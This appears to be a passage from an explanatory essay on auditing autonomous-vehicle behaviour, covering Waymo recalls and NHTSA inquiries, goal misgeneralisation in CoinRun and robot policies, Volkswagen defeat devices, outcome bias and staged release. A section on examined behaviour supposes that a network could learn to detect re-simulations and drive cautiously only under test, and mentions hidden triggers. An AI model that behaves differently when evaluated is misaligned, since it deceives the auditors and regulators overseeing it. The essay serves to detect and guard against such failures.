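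The second recall concerned vehicles that entered closed freeway construction zones and continued at speed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the software may have wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the zone. Waymo thus acknowledged from the start that a single outward behaviour might have more than one cause, which it had not done in the school-bus recall. A recall listing, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), gives the number of vehicles as 3,871 and records that Waymo began updating them on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June. California suspended Waymo's freeway driving that November.

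### The second federal inquiry

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to find out whether Waymo's fix was adequate and what caused the incidents that came after it. NHTSA states in its summary that most of the incidents it identified during the first inquiry happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), and was still open in early December.

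NHTSA can open a query without having found that the fix failed. The query could lead it to seek a new or wider recall, but NHTSA could also conclude that the November correction worked and that the later passes had other causes. The published counts don't show which outcome is warranted, because each count covers something different.

| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
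| Waymo | Citations linked to the recalled fault | 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 |
| Austin school district | Passes documented by bus cameras | August to 20 November 2025 | 19 |
| Austin school district | Violations | August 2025 to mid-January 2026 | 24 |
| Atlanta schools | Violations | May 2025 to January 2026 | 9 |
| NHTSA | All incidents identified in its first inquiry | Not published | Confidential |

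The Atlanta figure comes from *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). The figure covers a period that starts three months before the August release, so it may include passes the release could not have caused.

Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA's filing lists eight Austin citations but withholds the manufacturer's count and the total. The public figures alone do not show that most incidents came after the fix. If NHTSA counted Austin's first 19 passes, and all of them came before 17 November, it must have identified at least 20 later incidents. The district had added only five by mid-January, so the rest would have to come from later months, other cities or Waymo's own records.

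Even a confirmed majority would not show that the vehicles had become worse, because the period after the fix may be much longer than the period before it, and the fleet may have encountered more buses. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, but NHTSA's summary of the query does not include the number. Waymo's safety chief has mentioned only "thousands" of encounters a week across the country.

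The early counts from Austin are too small to show whether the vehicles began passing stopped school buses less often. Allowing for holidays, there were about 13 school weeks before 20 November and five between then and mid-January. The district recorded 19 passes in the first period and five in the second, so the recorded rate fell from about 1.5 a week to one. By a rough calculation, if the true rate had not changed, there would still be roughly a 30% chance that five or fewer of the 24 passes would fall in the second period.

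#### Waymo's defence

KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025) reports that Waymo, when it announced the recall, claimed its updated vehicles did better than human drivers around school buses. Waymo's 24 violations are a tiny share of the more than 7,000 that Austin had issued to vehicles of all kinds by January, but the rates can't be compared without knowing Waymo's share of the traffic past stopped buses. The school police prefer another figure, that about 98% of people who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. This comparison is harsh on Waymo because a violation by any vehicle in its fleet counts as a repeat, though a single correction can also reach every vehicle.

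In reply to the query, Waymo said that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This would be much stronger evidence than the early counts. April to early November contains roughly 20 school weeks. By the rule of three, 20 weeks without a citation put the upper bound on the citation rate at about one every seven weeks, compared with one a week around the turn of the year. This assumes that Waymo's claim is accurate, that the cameras and police checks continued as before, and that Waymo kept driving the same streets during school hours.

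If the citations did stop in March, four months after the November update, something other than that update may have stopped them. Waymo could have retrained the software that recognises bus signals, changed the question it asks remote staff, or trained the staff better. To judge the November remedy separately from any such later changes, NHTSA would have to sort the incidents by software version and cause. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* reports that Waymo supports further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that changes over time.

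## Unwanted behaviour that review after the fact misses

Waymo's vehicles passed stopped school buses often enough, and in front of enough cameras, for people to notice. Reviewers cannot find an unwanted learned behaviour that appears only in a situation no vehicle has encountered yet, and they also overlook some behaviours that are in the record.

### Two policies that fit one record

Suppose the vehicles in a fleet have stopped for every hand-held stop sign they have met, and everyone holding one wore an orange vest. This record fits both a policy of stopping for the sign, whoever holds it, and a policy of stopping only if the holder wears an orange vest. The two policies will differ when a police officer in a dark uniform holds up a sign after a crash, but no vehicle has met that situation yet.

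Call the policies A and B, and the record of situations and actions *D*. By Bayes' rule,

P(A | *D*) / P(B | *D*) = [P(*D* | A) / P(*D* | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

Both policies would have produced exactly the recorded actions, so the first factor on the right is 1. If the auditor thought A ten times as likely as B before reading the record, A is still ten times as likely afterwards, and another 10,000 encounters with orange vests won't change that. This is the most extreme form of the coverage problem, because importance weights can't correct for a situation that never appears in the record.

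The argument applies only to the record of actions. It doesn't show that B is likely, and the auditor may have other reasons to prefer A.

One such reason is that networks usually generalise smoothly, giving similar responses to similar scenes. A policy that stops for every hand-held sign except on one day in March also fits the record, but training would be unlikely to produce that exception, so an auditor can reasonably ignore it and many other strange policies. B is harder to dismiss, because a network that has only seen signs and vests together may have learned them as one object. Smoothness is a reason to expect a fairly simple rule, but A and B are both simple.

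### The coin at the end of the level

The standard demonstration of this problem uses the video game CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play the game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns points only by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The levels varied greatly in other ways, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a route.

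The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A simple program that only moved or jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay on the way. In one level the trained agent kept jumping against the end wall with the coin in view behind it. An auditor who looked only at outcomes would have concluded that the agent sought the coin in more than half the levels.

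A little variety in training can prevent this. Langosco and colleagues got much better results when they placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another replication, reports that training with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins everywhere else.

Ordinary training may give such cases too little weight if they are rare, because it optimises the average score. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows mathematically that near-optimal training of this kind can still produce the wrong goal. It proposes instead minimising the largest expected *regret*, the gap between the policy's reward and the best achievable one. Methods based on regret did better in simple grid worlds, though they didn't always find the minimax regret policy.

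### The same problem in robots

A game agent from 2021 is weak evidence about a modern vehicle, but more recent robot experiments show a similar pattern. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested models that succeed more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated robot-arm tasks whose test scenes are almost the same as the training scenes. When the researchers moved the target object, the arm reached for its old position, and when they removed the object, the arm grasped at the air.

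The paper's abstract describes a collapse to 0.0%, which slightly overstates the result, because the strongest model, pi0.5, still succeeded 38% of the time in one group of tasks with moved objects. Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures to memorised movements, so these robots may have lacked an ability that the coin agent had. That distinction matters to a developer, but an auditor with recordings of the standard tasks couldn't detect either problem, because a policy that looks for the object would make the same movements as one that reaches for its usual place.

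Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, produced a similar failure on a physical robot. They trained a model on one instruction with the camera always in position A, and on a second instruction with the camera always in position B. When they gave the robot the second instruction with the camera in position A, it carried out the first instruction.

They also worked out how strongly training data can link an irrelevant feature to the task. If the data come in two equal parts with no camera positions or tasks in common, the strength of the link on a scale from 0 to 1 is

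4 / (*C* + 4),

where *C* is the total variety of positions and tasks within the two parts, measured in bits. With one position and one task in each part, *C* is 0 and the link is 1, so the camera position completely gives away the task. With eight equally common positions and eight equally common tasks in each part, *C* is 12 and the link falls to 0.25. The formula assumes that position and task are unrelated within each part. A developer who combines driving data from two very different cities could create a similar link between a city's appearance and the behaviour its roads require.

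A review can find a misleading link learned in training once it has caused failures. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. In training, each motion had appeared mostly with one background colour. Against a white background, the robot often chose the wrong motion and succeeded only 44% of the time. The researchers identified the training examples responsible and rebalanced the data, which raised success to 84%. They could do this because they had already tested the robot in a situation that exposed the problem.

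### What internal inspection adds

Two networks that have always acted alike can still differ inside, so inspecting their internals may provide evidence that their actions don't. Langosco and colleagues' agent had two learned parts, a policy that chose its actions and a *critic* that estimated the reward to come. The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images, some with a coin and some without. The estimates were considerably higher when the agent was near the end of the level, but the coin made no discernible difference. This was good evidence that the agent had not learned to value the coin.

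The critic was less useful for working out what the agent would do. Its estimates were highest when the agent was touching the end wall, which suggested that the agent's goal was to reach the wall. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent carried on through it all 114 times it got there, because its policy was to keep moving right. An auditor who relied on the critic would have correctly ruled out the coin as the goal but wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

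Inspection can also help with robots. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) cites research that found internal features associated with memorised movements. If such a feature is active during a successful grasp, an auditor has reason to doubt that the robot was responding to the object's position. As with any probe, the auditor would still need to show that the feature affects the action. Auditors are also unlikely to look for a feature that represents something they have never thought of, such as orange vests.

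### What chosen tests add

The most direct way to tell two policies apart is to create the missing situation. A tester in dark clothes could hold up a stop sign on a closed road and find out in an afternoon whether the vehicle follows A or B. Editing the vest's colour in old recordings would be quicker but less certain.

*ExceptionDrive* (2026) applies this idea to driving by editing hazards into recorded scenes. Some planners stayed close to the path they had chosen in the original scene and drove into the hazard. Others changed course, but by too little or in the wrong direction. An auditor who had only the original scenes could not have seen either failure.

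Thinking of the right test is hard. With 30 yes-or-no features of a scene, such as rain, darkness or an orange vest, there are 435 pairs of features and 27,405 sets of four. A tester can work through the pairs and find B, which depends on a sign and a vest, but could easily miss a behaviour that depends on four features at once. Passing a test also rules out only some of the rivals. A vehicle that stops for the officer might still ignore a sign that a child holds up.

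Software may be able to suggest tests. Aligned AI, Armstrong and colleagues' company, used its own algorithm to compare rewarded scenes from training with images from 50 levels where the coin had moved. It produced two possible goals that both fitted the training, reaching the end and getting the coin, and a person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. After more training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels.

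The company has an interest in this result, and the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. But an auditor could use the same idea and test situations in which two plausible goals lead to different actions. The main limitation is that the algorithm needed images of levels with the coin in a new place, so it could not have suggested a situation that nobody had recorded or imagined.

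### Behaviour that depends on being examined

Even a well-chosen test can give the wrong result if a system behaves differently during tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen installed software in diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit. Engineers wrote this software deliberately, so the behaviour was not learned.

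Cooper and Levy describe such *defeat devices* as a way for manufacturers to appear to meet standards when they certify their own cars. They mention an earlier case from 1995, in which Cadillacs disabled their emissions control when the air conditioning was on.

Measurements of Volkswagen's cars in use showed that they behaved differently on the road than in certification tests. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that in 2014 a West Virginia University team and the International Council on Clean Transportation published an independent analysis that cast doubt on the cars' emissions in everyday use. Regulators demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second set of engine settings only for certification tests.

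The researchers succeeded because they measured the exhaust while the software was using its normal settings. An auditor who repeated the certification test would have got a pass every time. More repeats or more accurate laboratory instruments would only have made the auditor more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Post-mission audits have an advantage here because most of their evidence comes from ordinary operation. They lose it when the auditor relies on replays or simulations, which software could in principle distinguish from a real drive. A network might learn to do this by accident. For example, if a developer uses mainly simulated scenes to train it to be cautious, it might associate caution with the look of rendered images. It would then drive carefully in every re-simulation and less carefully on the road. Comparing unchanged re-simulations with the original missions could reveal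 this. A trained network can also contain a hidden trigger, a rare input that switches it to different behaviour, and missions without that input may look normal.

### Bad decisions that turn out well

Reviewers can also misjudge a decision because they know how it turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to judge medical decisions whose risks they knew. In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life but kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision from −3 ("incorrect and inexcusable") to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had the same information in both versions. Across all the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70.

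This is *outcome bias*, and people can show it even when they know they shouldn't. The researchers asked eight of the students afterwards whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias. So did the ratings of all four who said they hadn't taken outcomes into account. These numbers are very small, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people online and also found an effect of outcomes (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*).

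In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, forty people judged choices between gambles after learning what the rejected option would have paid. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated a choice about five points higher when the rejected option had turned out badly. A re-simulation gives reviewers the same kind of information. If the simulated run without braking ends in a collision, reviewers may judge the braking more favourably, even if the vehicle had no sign of danger when it braked.

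Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be useful evidence when the decision-maker knew things the judge doesn't. A reviewer with a full mission record needs that evidence less, because the record contains most of the information the vehicle had.

The larger problem is that people rarely investigate decisions that turn out well. Suppose a fleet's vehicles fail to detect a pedestrian at the kerb 1,000 times in a year, and in two of those cases the pedestrian steps out and the vehicle brakes late. The company will review those two and may treat them as freak events. The other 998 involve the same error, but nobody reviews them because the pedestrian stayed on the kerb.

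Auditors can reduce both effects by including randomly chosen missions without incidents and by stopping each recording at the moment of decision, so that reviewers judge the decision before they see what happened next. Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome is unlikely to be enough, since the students in Baron and Hershey's study already believed that they should.

### The cost of finding out afterwards

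Even a perfect reviewer can start only after the behaviour has put someone at risk. The expected number of events before a correction is

*N* = *r* × *m* × *t*,

where *r* is the chance of the event on each mission, *m* is the number of missions a day, and *t* is the number of days until the correction is in place.

Suppose a company has 3,000 vehicles that each run 20 missions a day, and a dangerous behaviour occurs once in 200,000 missions, or 0.3 times a day on average. If reviewers notice one event in four, they first notice the behaviour after an average of four events, or about 13 days. If the company then needs 40 days to find the cause, correct it, test the correction and install it, another 12 events occur on average, which makes 16 in all. If one event in 20 injures someone, there is about a 55% chance of at least one injury before the correction is installed.

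Other safeguards can reduce this number in different ways. The table uses the same invented figures.

| Arrangement | Average days until reviewers notice | Average harmful events before correction |
|---|---|---|
| Review only | 13 | 16 |
| Only a tenth of the fleet runs the release until the correction | 133 | 5.2 |
| A monitor stops 80% of events and records every one it stops | 4 | 2.6 |
| A test before release includes the situation and reveals the fault | Not needed | 0 |

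In a *staged release*, a company installs new software on part of the fleet first. Reviewers still need four events on average before they notice one, but fewer events follow while the company works on the correction. However, no company is likely to wait 133 days. A two-week trial with 300 vehicles would cover 84,000 missions and give reviewers only about a 10% chance of noticing this behaviour. If the behaviour occurred once in 5,000 missions, the chance would be more than 98%. Staged release is therefore good at catching common faults, but a trial in the same streets as before may never include the police officer with the sign.

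Monitoring during operation can prevent harm before anyone knows why the network failed. It can also speed up the review if each intervention triggers a recording. The 80% in the table would be optimistic for a monitor that uses the same perception system as the planner, because both could miss the same pedestrian. A monitor that checks only for collisions would let a vehicle pass the officer's sign on an empty road.

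Tests before release can prevent every unwanted event, but only if they include the situations that cause those events. Cooper and Levy contrast US drug regulation, which requires clinical trials before a drug goes on sale, with vehicle regulation, in which manufacturers certify their own cars and the regulator's strongest power is to order a recall. They want stronger checks on autonomous vehicles before deployment.

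Auditors can help testers choose what to check by searching old missions for things that always occurred together. If everyone holding a sign in the logs wears an orange vest, testers should test the next release with a person who holds a sign but wears no vest.
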